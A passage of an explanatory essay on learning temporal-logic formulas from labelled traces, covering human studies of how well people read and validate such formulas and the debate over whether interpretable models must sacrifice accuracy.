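| (s₅ > 0.003) U[1,3) (s₀ = 0) | 3 | 15.67% | 38 minutes |

The longer formula classifies 11 more of the 300 runs correctly, but took about 60 times as long to find. It also introduces a second signal with a threshold of 0.003, which an engineer would have to interpret. The shorter formula seems the better choice for a first description of the strategy, although an error rate of almost one in five makes both formulas too unreliable to use as detectors.

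More recent learners fit the formula by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error. Counting misclassified traces doesn't work for this purpose, because small changes to a threshold usually leave the count the same. The learners use robustness instead, the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates a formula. If y is +1 for a positive trace and −1 for a negative one, and ρ is the robustness, a common choice of loss is

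log(1 + e^(−yρ)).

A positive trace with robustness 2 contributes 0.13 to this loss, and one with robustness −2 contributes 2.13. Any increase in the margin now reduces the loss a little, so the program can use the change in loss to determine which way to move a threshold.

The network TLINet also learns the formula's structure. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) explains how its layers correspond to the parts of a formula. Some layers compare the signal with thresholds, others apply "always" or "eventually" over an interval, and others join the results with "and" or "or". During training, the network makes each choice between two operators at random, with a probability it adjusts, and smooth functions replace the sharp ends of the intervals. The trained network can be written as an STL formula whose robustness decides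 the label.

*Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces STELLE, which keeps more of the neural network. STELLE starts from a fixed collection of short, varied STL formulas and calculates how closely a signal matches each one. A conventional neural network turns these values into a decision. STELLE then works out which formulas contributed most, adjusts their thresholds, simplifies them and joins them into an explanation. The simplification step rewrites ¬G[0,20] G[5,10](x ≤ 0.3) as F[5,30](x > 0.3), for example.

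Ferfoglia and colleagues report accuracy competitive with black-box classifiers on ten public datasets, including recordings of movement, heart activity and brain activity. For deep networks such as ResNet and InceptionTime, the comparison uses results from a 2021 benchmark study. Some of the datasets are small. The one on atrial fibrillation has only 15 test signals, so misclassifying one more signal lowers the accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

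The accuracy reported for STELLE also measures the decisions of the network, not the formulas that a person reads, so a high accuracy is little evidence that someone could predict the labels from the formulas alone. Ferfoglia and colleagues therefore measure separately how well the formulas distinguish the classes, and count their nodes and variables. In TLINet, the formula itself is the classifier, so the reported accuracy is the formula's own.

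### Accuracy on the sample and on new traces

All the trade-offs so far concern accuracy on the given traces. What usually matters is accuracy on new ones, and the two can rank formulas differently. There are 256 possible robot traces with four steps, and G(p → F d) gives the right label for each of them. Counting how often other formulas agree with it gives their accuracy beyond the sample:

| Formula | Size | Sample, correct labels | Sample, v1 mislabelled | All four-step traces |
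|---|---|---|---|---|
| F d | 2 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 72% |
| X F d | 3 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 77% |
| F G d | 3 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 83% |
| G(p → F d) | 5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 100% |
| p → G(p → F d) | 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 84% |

With v1 mislabelled, the formula of size six matches every label in the sample but misclassifies 42 of the 256 traces. Removing its first condition, which only accounted for the wrong label, leaves the right rule, which does worse on the sample but better on the other traces. Shortening the formula further to F d removes part of the rule itself and increases the error to 28%. Because F d and the right rule have the same score on the sample, the learner cannot tell from the six labels where to stop shortening.

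Larger samples do contain such information, and the counting argument for consistent formulas extends to formulas with errors. Under the same assumptions of random draws and correct labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error of one formula on m traces is likely to fall below its real error. Applying it to every formula in a finite set H shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each of them has a real error of at most

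sample error + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With 95% confidence, the second term comes to the following for the robot's language:

| Number of traces | Formulas of up to five nodes | Formulas of up to ten nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.3% | 32.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.4% | 10.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 3.3% |

With 100 traces, a ten-node formula has a better guarantee than a five-node formula only if its sample error is more than nine percentage points lower. With 10,000 traces, a difference of one point is enough. A shorter formula is therefore most likely to be worth some extra errors when data are scarce. However, the guarantees are upper limits on the error, so the longer formula may still do better in practice. The direct way to find out is to compare the formulas on traces set aside before learning.

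A low error on fresh traces applies only to traces from the same source. Suppose a formula ignores second pickups, and so misclassifies 2% of runs with one object and 30% of runs with two. If a tenth of the test runs have two objects, its error is 4.8%. In a busier warehouse where half of the runs have two objects, its error is 16%.

Wang, Li and colleagues address this kind of change in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026). They assume that the right label for a given run stays the same and only the frequency of different runs changes. They weight each old run by its frequency in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one. In the warehouse example, runs with two objects get a weight of 5 and the others about 0.56, and the weighted error on the old runs is 16%. Real signals seldom fall into two neat groups, so Wang and colleagues estimate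 the weights from how closely the old and new runs cluster around each signal. They also use a small set of runs from the new setting to adjust the formula.

Their method uses conformal prediction, which sets aside some labelled runs and measures how strongly each label disagrees with the formula's robustness. For a target of 90% and 99 such runs, the threshold is the 90th smallest disagreement. The program then gives a new run every label whose disagreement is within the threshold, which may be one label, both or neither. If old and new runs come from the same source, the labels given include the right one with a probability of at least 90%. After a change of setting, the weights have to correct the threshold, so the guarantee depends on how accurately they are estimated. If the new setting produces runs of a kind that never occurred in the old one, weighting the old runs cannot make up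 for their absence.

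## Whether people understand the learned formulas

Researchers who learn formulas from traces usually call the results interpretable, but they rarely define the word. It can mean at least four things:

- Every symbol in the formula has a defined meaning, unlike the weights of a neural network.
- The formula is short.
- A person can simulate it, which means working out correctly whether a given trace satisfies it.
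- A person can validate it, which means judging whether all the behaviour it allows is acceptable.

According to *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), when researchers in formal methods call a formula interpretable, they mostly seem to mean that its symbols have defined meanings. Sometimes they also mean that the formula is not too large, without saying how large is too large.

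The robot's formulas show that a description can have some of these properties and lack others. The list of differences between the six traces has 17 distinct subformulas, but it is easy to simulate because it depends only on the first three steps of a run. F G d has size three but is easy to misread. Read aloud as "eventually always a delivery", it seems to describe a robot that starts delivering and never stops. On a finite trace it means only that the last step has a delivery, so it is true of {p}{d}{p}{d}.

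G(p → F d) is short and, with some practice, easy to simulate. But someone who wants the robot to deliver every object might approve it without thinking of the run {p}{p}{d}, which the formula allows even though the robot may still be holding one of the two objects.

Knowing what each symbol means is also not enough to understand a whole formula. Siu and colleagues cite a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer of students learning Z, another specification language. The students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%.

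### Claims without tests

Siu and colleagues searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable", to see how researchers support the claim of interpretability. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social science research in support, but none used it in its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors. Siu and colleagues name two papers discussed earlier, one by Camacho and McIlraith and one by Mohammadinejad and colleagues, as examples of the claim.

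The search covered one database and a few keywords, so it may have missed papers that tested their formulas on readers. However, papers have continued to claim that formulas are interpretable because of their notation. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning*, from 2026, describes its formulas as specifications that network operators can validate, understand and act upon. It reports that a check on complexity made the formulas more interpretable, which equates low complexity with being understood.

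### Does the specification guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment on validation with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in STL, the logic of thresholds and time intervals. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game for blue, and could choose between three answers:

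- valid
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy the specification
- invalid, because some plan satisfies the specification and blue still loses

A similar question would be whether X F d guarantees that the robot delivers everything it picks up. The correct answer is no, because v3 = {p}{d}{p} satisfies the formula but ends with an undelivered object.

Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and earned money for every correct answer. Each case showed the raw formula, an English text with one condition per line, or a decision tree. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

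The participants' score of 45% was better than the 33% or so expected from random guessing among the three possible answers. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the specification allows. In the robot example, someone doing this would think of {p}{d}, see that it satisfies X F d, and approve the formula. People who check a real system this way will tend to miss the failures they are supposed to find.

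Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the only difficulty. The complexity of the specification made no significant difference either, but the specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols, with two to four levels of nesting, and errors tended to increase slightly with complexity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a formula of size 30 is as easy to validate as one of size three.

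Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The difference was statistically significant but was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, though their scores varied widely. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident whether or not their answers were correct.

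### Asking people to construct example runs

If people approve a specification after imagining a single good run, making them construct several might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 participants and a simpler game, in which the blue player has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

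Two of the three groups had to support their answers by constructing runs that satisfied the specification. They needed three runs that won the game before answering "valid", or one that lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked each run and rejected it if it did not satisfy the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No runs required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
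| Runs required, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Runs required, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Each group had only about 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who had given up. A standard calculation from the reported figures puts the effect of runs with feedback between a loss of about six points and a gain of about 16, which rules out a dramatic improvement but not a useful one.

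The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments is not evidence of progress, because the second used a different game, different specifications and one fewer possible answer.

The constructed runs also show how well people could simulate the specifications. Without feedback, 34% of the runs violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some were off by a single time step, while in others participants ignored whole parts of the formula. With feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 runs. Participants in that group had to correct such mistakes before continuing, and still got a third of the answers wrong.

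One reason is that a single losing run proves a specification invalid, but no number of winning runs can prove it valid. Some participants realised this, including one who imagined a robot that wanted to get caught and asked whether the specification would allow this.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Some mistakes come from the operators themselves. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began collecting them after a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They surveyed students on a logic course and researchers who already knew LTL, and asked them to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. These are the shares of wrong answers in three of the surveys:

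| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

A common misconception about "until" is that p U d is true as long as p keeps holding, even if d never comes. People who believe this would wrongly accept the trace {p}{p}, in which the robot picks things up at every step and delivers nothing. About half of the 57 students made this mistake when translating into English, and so did two of the researchers.

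Another misconception is that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer, rewritten with the robot's letters, was F(p ∧ X G ¬p), "eventually there is a pickup, and after it no more pickups". This formula is true of {p}{p}{}, which has two pickups, because F can refer to the second one. Fifteen students and two researchers in formal methods made this error. The same belief affected how some participants read F G d. They counted a formula of this form as true only if the first occurrence began an unbroken stretch to the end, so they would reject {d}{p}{d}, although it satisfies F G d.

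Finite traces cause further misunderstandings. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed two groups of students who had been taught LTLf, as well as attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics. One question used a formula that, in the robot's letters, is G(p → X(¬p ∧ X p)). It requires every pickup to be followed by a step without one and then by another pickup. Because this pattern cannot continue forever in a finite run, the formula is true only of runs without any pickup. Seven answers missed this, including one that said only that the trace needs at least three steps.

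In the same survey, six students gave F G green as an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state". This is correct for finite traces, but an infinite trace has no final state. Both kinds of trace use the same notation, so a reader of F G d has to know which kind the learner used.

These trained groups were much better at simulating a formula than at explaining it. They made errors in 2% to 8% of answers when judging whether a given trace satisfied a formula, 16% to 20% when describing a formula in English, and 21% to 34% when writing one.

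People make more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, which is a reason to have an algorithm learn the formulas from examples. The user still has to read the result, though, and the formulas in these surveys were short and described simple things like coloured lights. Both teams suspect that more complicated formulas cause more problems.

Practice may reduce such errors. The *LTL Tutor*, an online program from brownplt that grew out of this research, gives learners exercises that target their particular misconceptions. But the results from the group that received feedback suggest that people who can simulate a specification correctly may still fail to validate it.

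### Learned rules that helped people

The best evidence in favour of readable descriptions comes from logic programs. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines a program's comprehensibility as people's average accuracy when they study it briefly and then simulate it from memory to classify new cases.

In their main experiment, researchers disguised the relation "grandparent" as a relation between invented chemicals. Participants could not work out the relation from examples alone, but they could apply the definition that a learning program had found. This meets Donald Michie's 1988 standard for "ultra-strong machine learning", which requires a program to teach people something that makes them perform better than they would after studying the data themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems for science should aim for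 this standard, which lets researchers measure the quality of an explanation.

Another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues suggests that shorter descriptions are not always easier to understand. They gave 78 students definitions of four family relations under meaningless names and asked seven questions about each. The reported scores average 6.2 correct answers for "great-grandparent", although some students saw it written out as eight separate rules, and only 4.2 for "ancestor", which has just four rules. "Ancestor" is harder because its definition refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. It also always came last, so tiredness may have lowered its scores.

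Shortening "great-grandparent" to three rules by introducing a separate rule for "parent" had at most a weak effect. For all four relations, students who recognised the relation and could name it answered more questions correctly. Recognition may help people apply a rule, or it may just be a sign that they have understood it.

The form of the rules can also matter. Muggleton and colleagues report that in a 2011 study by Huysmans and others, people answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with the other formats tested. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and others, people who described a class from a decision set, whose rules apply independently of each other, were three times as accurate as those who used a decision list, which fits the earlier point that long decision lists are hard to read. On length, a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson found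 that people considered more complex models less understandable in only one of two cases.

Familiar phrases can help people write specifications. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 participants express rules for business processes in three notations. Their answers were correct more often with ready-made patterns, such as "response", than with LTL or an event-processing language.

Learned rules can also do harm. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, reports an experiment with simple two-player games in which some participants received a strategy that a program had learned. These participants played better than those who learned on their own when the mental effort the strategy required stayed within certain limits, and worse when it exceeded them.

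### Is validation too hard a test?

The experiments with logic programs tested whether people could apply a rule to new cases, while in the STL experiments they had to judge every run that a specification allows. One could argue that the second task is much harder, and that performance on it is weak evidence of whether the formulas are readable. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that validation is particularly demanding because people have to foresee every consequence of a specification.

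There is much truth in this. Someone can understand every sentence of a tax law and still miss a loophole. In the grid games, participants had to combine the specification with the map and search through a very large number of plans, so a wrong answer may come from an incomplete search rather than a misread formula. Computers are better at such searches, and if "blue wins" is written as a formula, a program can check whether the specification guarantees it. But the games stand in for cases where nobody has managed to write down what people want. Most participants had also only just learned the notation. Neither experiment used formulas that an algorithm had learned from labelled runs.

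But the reply is not enough to support the usual claims of interpretability. People were also unreliable at reading formulas, since a third of the unchecked runs broke the specification and even researchers misdescribed about one short formula in seven. And validation is one of the uses that researchers advertise, for example in the 2026 paper on network operators. If by "interpretable" they mean only that a person can apply a formula to one trace, they are claiming much less, and a computer can do that without mistakes.

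How much this matters depends on how the formula is used. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure can use a formula without foreseeing every run, as long as it draws attention to a suspicious event that the engineer can then investigate in the program itself. Someone who approves a system after reading its formula has no such check. The experiments give good reason to distrust that approval, but much less reason to doubt that formulas help engineers find faults.

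### Formulas in plain English

One possible remedy is to translate the formula into ordinary language, most simply with fixed templates. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) generates test sentences this way, with "always φ holds" for G φ and "φ₁ holds until φ₂ holds" for φ₁ U φ₂. With a similar template for F, the formula F G d becomes "eventually always d holds", which misleads readers in the same way as the formula. Literal translation leaves such sources of confusion in place, which may partly explain why the English text did not help in the capture-the-flag experiment.

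Language models can write more natural sentences, but they may add or omit something. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which translates people's instructions into temporal logic, checks for this. One prompt tells a model to describe exactly what the formula states, without guessing what the user meant. Another has a model compare this description with the original instruction, including the objects, the order of events and any negations. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain which part of a requirement corresponds to which part of the formula, so that people without training in logic can check the formula. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

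Both methods start from a sentence that somebody wrote. A formula learned from traces has no such sentence, so its English description can only be compared with the formula and the traces. One possible check is to have people label new traces using only the description and see whether their labels match the formula's.

Plain-language explanations can make people feel they understand more. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners rated software requirements derived from regulations, first without explanations and then with them. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and the rate at which they identified concerns rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. Part of the increase may come from seeing the requirements a second time. The requirements were also not written in temporal logic.

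Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used a stricter test. A program learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible locations most evenly. Language models then explained the learned logic programs in English, and experts selected which explanations to use, prioritising correctness. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 62 received these explanations, 42 received short ones written by experts, and 40 learned only from practice and feedback. All of them then had to choose the most informative first test in circuits, water pipes and ordered lists.

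The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three settings. For circuits, the experts' explanations did help the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem, while the language models' explanations did not. This result is tentative because Ai and colleagues looked at the subgroup only after the planned analysis. The language models were DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may write better explanations.

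Ai and colleagues had language models judge explanations, and the models rated this kind of machine-written explanation above the shorter, hand-made templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. The models' criteria included depth and detail, while the experts' explanations in the human trial were brief and focused on the central rule. A high score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

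## Whether interpretable models must be less accurate

Many people assume that a readable model must give up some accuracy. The assumption mixes a mathematical fact with an empirical claim.

Let H₂ be a class of models and H₁ the simpler ones among them. The most accurate model in H₁ also belongs to H₂, so the best model in H₂ is at least as accurate. Restricting a learner to H₁ therefore can't improve the best possible fit, but it doesn't always worsen it. For the robot's six traces, lowering the size limit from ten nodes to five removes about 85 million formulas without reducing the best accuracy, because G(p → F d) remains and gets every trace right. With a limit of four, the best remaining formula gets one trace wrong.

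The empirical claim concerns the models that people actually obtain, and how well these do on new data. Three things can make a learned model worse than the best model in H₂:

- **Restriction.** The best model in H₁ may be worse than the best in H₂.
- **Limited data.** The model that looks best on the sample may not be the best on new cases.
- **Incomplete search.** The program may not find the model that looks best on the sample.

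Choosing from a smaller class of models can add error because of the restriction, but it usually reduces the error due to limited data, because fewer models can fit the data by luck. In the earlier example with a wrong label, the formula that matched every label did worse on new traces than a shorter rule that missed one. Mathematics alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger in a given problem.

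### The best tree and the tree a program finds

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally needs complex models, and called this the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman had graded CART, a 1984 tree-learning program he helped write, rather than decision trees in general.

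CART picks its splits by rules of thumb and does not minimise any overall measure of error. For example, suppose a run is good exactly when one of two propositions is true but not both, and all combinations are equally common. Neither proposition alone helps separate good runs from bad ones, so a program that judges one split at a time has no basis for choosing either, even though a tree that tests both classifies every run correctly.

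Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CART rarely produces a tree close to the best one, even when researchers rerun it many times on parts of the data. A comparison between CART and a modern neural network therefore mixes any accuracy lost by keeping the model readable with accuracy lost by using an old search method.

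The better search can take a lot of computing time. *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (2024) describes a method that finds short Boolean formulas for seven public datasets. These formulas are about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, which combine tens to thousands of trees. In the worst case the search took days on a high-performance system, while the other methods could run much faster on an ordinary laptop. Searches for temporal formulas have the same problem. When an exact learner runs out of time, we can't conclude that no short, accurate formula exists.

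### The Rashomon set

Rudin and her co-authors have also tried to explain why simple, accurate models should exist. They start from another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class H as the models whose error on the sample is within a margin θ of the lowest:

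R(H, θ) = { f in H : error(f) ≤ lowest error in H + θ }.

For a finite class, the Rashomon ratio is the number of models in this set divided by the number in the whole class.

The robot's language has ten formulas of at most two nodes: p, d, and each of them preceded by ¬, X, F or G. On the six traces, ¬d, X d and F d get four right, the formula d gets two, and the other six get three. With θ = 0 the Rashomon set has three members and the ratio is 30%. If the margin allows one more error, the ratio is 90%. Larger classes give these results for θ = 0:

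| Nodes allowed | Formulas | Best result | Formulas that reach it | Rashomon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 10 | 4 of 6 | 3 | 30% |
| up to 3 | 58 | 5 of 6 | 4 | 7% |
| up to 5 | 2,682 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.04% |

As the class grows, the ratio falls and the best result improves. A high ratio therefore means only that many models in the class perform nearly as well as its best one, which may itself be poor.

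Two of the four formulas in the middle row repeat the others, since F X d means the same as X F d, and G F d the same as F G d. Semenova and her co-authors avoid such double counting with a second ratio, which counts labellings of the sample rather than formulas. For temporal logic without a size limit, this ratio gives no information about the problem. Every possible labelling of six distinct traces has a formula that produces it, so with one error allowed the ratio is always (1 + 6)/2⁶, or 11%, whether the labels follow a simple rule or are random.

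The argument against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy has two premises. Noise in the outcomes makes many models nearly equal in accuracy, and a large set of nearly equal models probably contains a simple one. If both are true, a simple model with close to the best accuracy often exists where outcomes are noisy, as in medicine, lending and criminal justice.

### Whether noise makes models equal

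The first premise is mainly that random label flips shrink the measured differences between models, as they did for temporal formulas. If random flips change a quarter of the labels, two models whose errors differ by ten percentage points appear only five points apart, so a margin of 5% includes both.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add the behaviour of the analyst and describe a path of four steps:

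1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. For a model with error e, this variance is e(1 − e). Flipping a fifth of the labels raises a 10% error to 26%, and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variance, a model's error on the sample is a less reliable guide to its error on new data.
3. The analyst notices the difference when testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best.

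They tested the last step on 19 datasets, where the ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more features. In another experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 random draws at each noise level, and the number of small trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

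The fourth step supports less than it seems to, because the ratio compares models only with the best of their own class. The robot's ten smallest formulas have a high ratio even though none of them is good. The third step shows whether the simpler class is accurate enough, by measuring its accuracy on the data at hand.

The source of the noise also matters. If nobody can know today whether a borrower will lose a job next year, two models that predict defaults equally well are equally good for the lender's purpose. But if the noise comes from careless labelling, two models whose accuracy differs by five points on the recorded labels may differ by ten points on the correct ones. A simple model can then be nearly as accurate as the correct model on the recorded labels but clearly worse at the actual task.

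### Whether a large set contains a simple model

In one version of the second premise, the simple models are a random sample from the complex class. If 1% of the models in the complex class are good, the probability that 500 models drawn at random include at least one good model is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

Real ratios are much smaller. Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated them for decision trees of depth seven on 38 public datasets, with a margin of five percentage points. Even the ratios they classify as large are around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, a random selection would need more than 10³⁹ models to be likely to include a good one. They call the assumption of random selection artificial and offer it only for intuition.

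Their main theorem assumes instead that simple models lie close to complex ones. The distance between two formulas can be the share of traces on which they disagree, in which case their errors differ by at most that distance. If every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ, the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. A larger set has room for more balls and therefore more simple models.

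The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption. By assumption, some simple model lies within δ of the most accurate complex model, so the simple model's error is at most δ higher, however few good models there are. The number of good models matters more if only some complex models have simple neighbours, because a larger set offers more chances of finding one that does.

Rudin and colleagues consider the closeness assumption reasonable because small trees can approximate deeper ones. Sometimes they cannot. Suppose a run is positive exactly when an odd number of ten propositions are true at its first step, and all combinations are equally common. A tree that tests all ten can be perfect. In a tree of depth nine, every path leaves at least one proposition untested, and half of the runs that follow the path are positive. Such a tree is right exactly half the time. Flipping a quarter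 of the labels lowers the deep tree's accuracy to 75% and leaves the other at 50%, so noise alone does not produce a good simple model. (An automaton with few states could count the propositions one after another, which shows again that simplicity depends on the language.)

The best defence of the premise is that such cases seem to be rare in practice. Semenova and colleagues compared five methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on the 38 datasets. Wherever the ratio was large, the methods performed within about five percentage points of each other, on both the sample and new data. Results were equally close on some datasets with small ratios, so the ratio does not reliably predict the outcome. Comparing a simple method with a complex one on held-out data also gives a more direct answer than the ratio.

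### Comparisons on tabular data

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a named feature, such as age or number of late payments. One much-discussed dataset comes from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, which released it in 2018 for a competition on explaining black boxes. It has 23 features from people's credit histories, and the task is to predict who will default on a loan. Rudin and colleagues report these accuracies on new cases:

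| Model | Readable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | no | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | no | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | no | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | no | 72.7% |
| Decision tree with seven leaves | yes | about 72% |
| Logistic regression | yes | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | yes | 73.8% |

Most of these figures are averages over ten test sets. Results varied by about two points between sets, so the differences between the best models are too small to rank them. The black boxes had no visible advantage here, although the organisers had believed that no model could be both readable and accurate on these data. A program found the small tree in about eight seconds.

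The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. Scrambling the feature that summarises external risk estimates increased the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. Logistic regression depended most on how much of their available credit people were using, but the additive model hardly depended on this. People reading different models would therefore get different ideas of what matters. The Rashomon effect may make a simple, accurate model more likely to exist, but it also means that such a model need not describe how the outcomes came about. For example, the short formulas X F d and F G d were both fully accurate on the robot's first four traces, but neither was the correct description.

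Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) found a small advantage for black boxes in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, where they compared several models as reference points for a different question. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, on eight classification datasets with 20 random splits of each. Four tuned black boxes averaged 0.917. An additive model, which sums one curve per feature, reached 0.900, and a linear model reached 0.883.

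The additive model thus ranked 10.0% of such pairs wrongly and the black boxes 8.3%, so the additive model made about a fifth more mistakes. Choosing the best of the four black boxes for each dataset would probably widen the gap. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between features. An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it cannot express that a pickup is a problem only if no delivery follows. A small tree or a short formula can express this, so the result counts against additive models but not against every readable model.

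Broader comparisons suggest that the differences in accuracy are small. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Interpretable models are therefore not always less accurate, though they could still be modestly less accurate on some datasets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) credits Hand with the older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on how serious the consequences of an error are.

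Averages can also hide the datasets on which a readable model fails. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier evaluations for often looking only at aggregated performance. It evaluates 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and relates the results to the characteristics of the data, which is more useful to someone with a particular dataset than knowing which method wins overall.

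### When readability improves accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss much of the benefit of an interpretable model, because in practice people look at the results, correct the data and train again.

Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included repair notes typed by dispatchers and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Readable models let the engineers see what the predictions relied on, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how they were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were small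 ones with meaningful features. The example is persuasive evidence that checking data is valuable, but it does not show how much of the improvement required a readable model, because nobody ran a second project with black boxes and equally careful checks.

Complexity can also cause errors when people use a model. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 items of information about a person. If clerks mistype 1% of them independently, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake. According to Rudin, three short rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does, with far fewer items to mistype.

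She concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument is strong when a developer is free to choose the model, but it is less useful to someone who has to describe an existing system.

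### Images, language and raw signals

The case against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is much weaker for images and text. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields, and attributes this to the absence of noise. A picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, so a good enough model can be almost perfect, whereas on noisy problems no model can be much more accurate than the rest.

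Noise cannot be the whole explanation. Rudin and colleagues point out that the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are not noisy, yet almost every method does well on it because the classes lie far apart. The robot's labels contain no noise either, and a formula of size five fits them perfectly.

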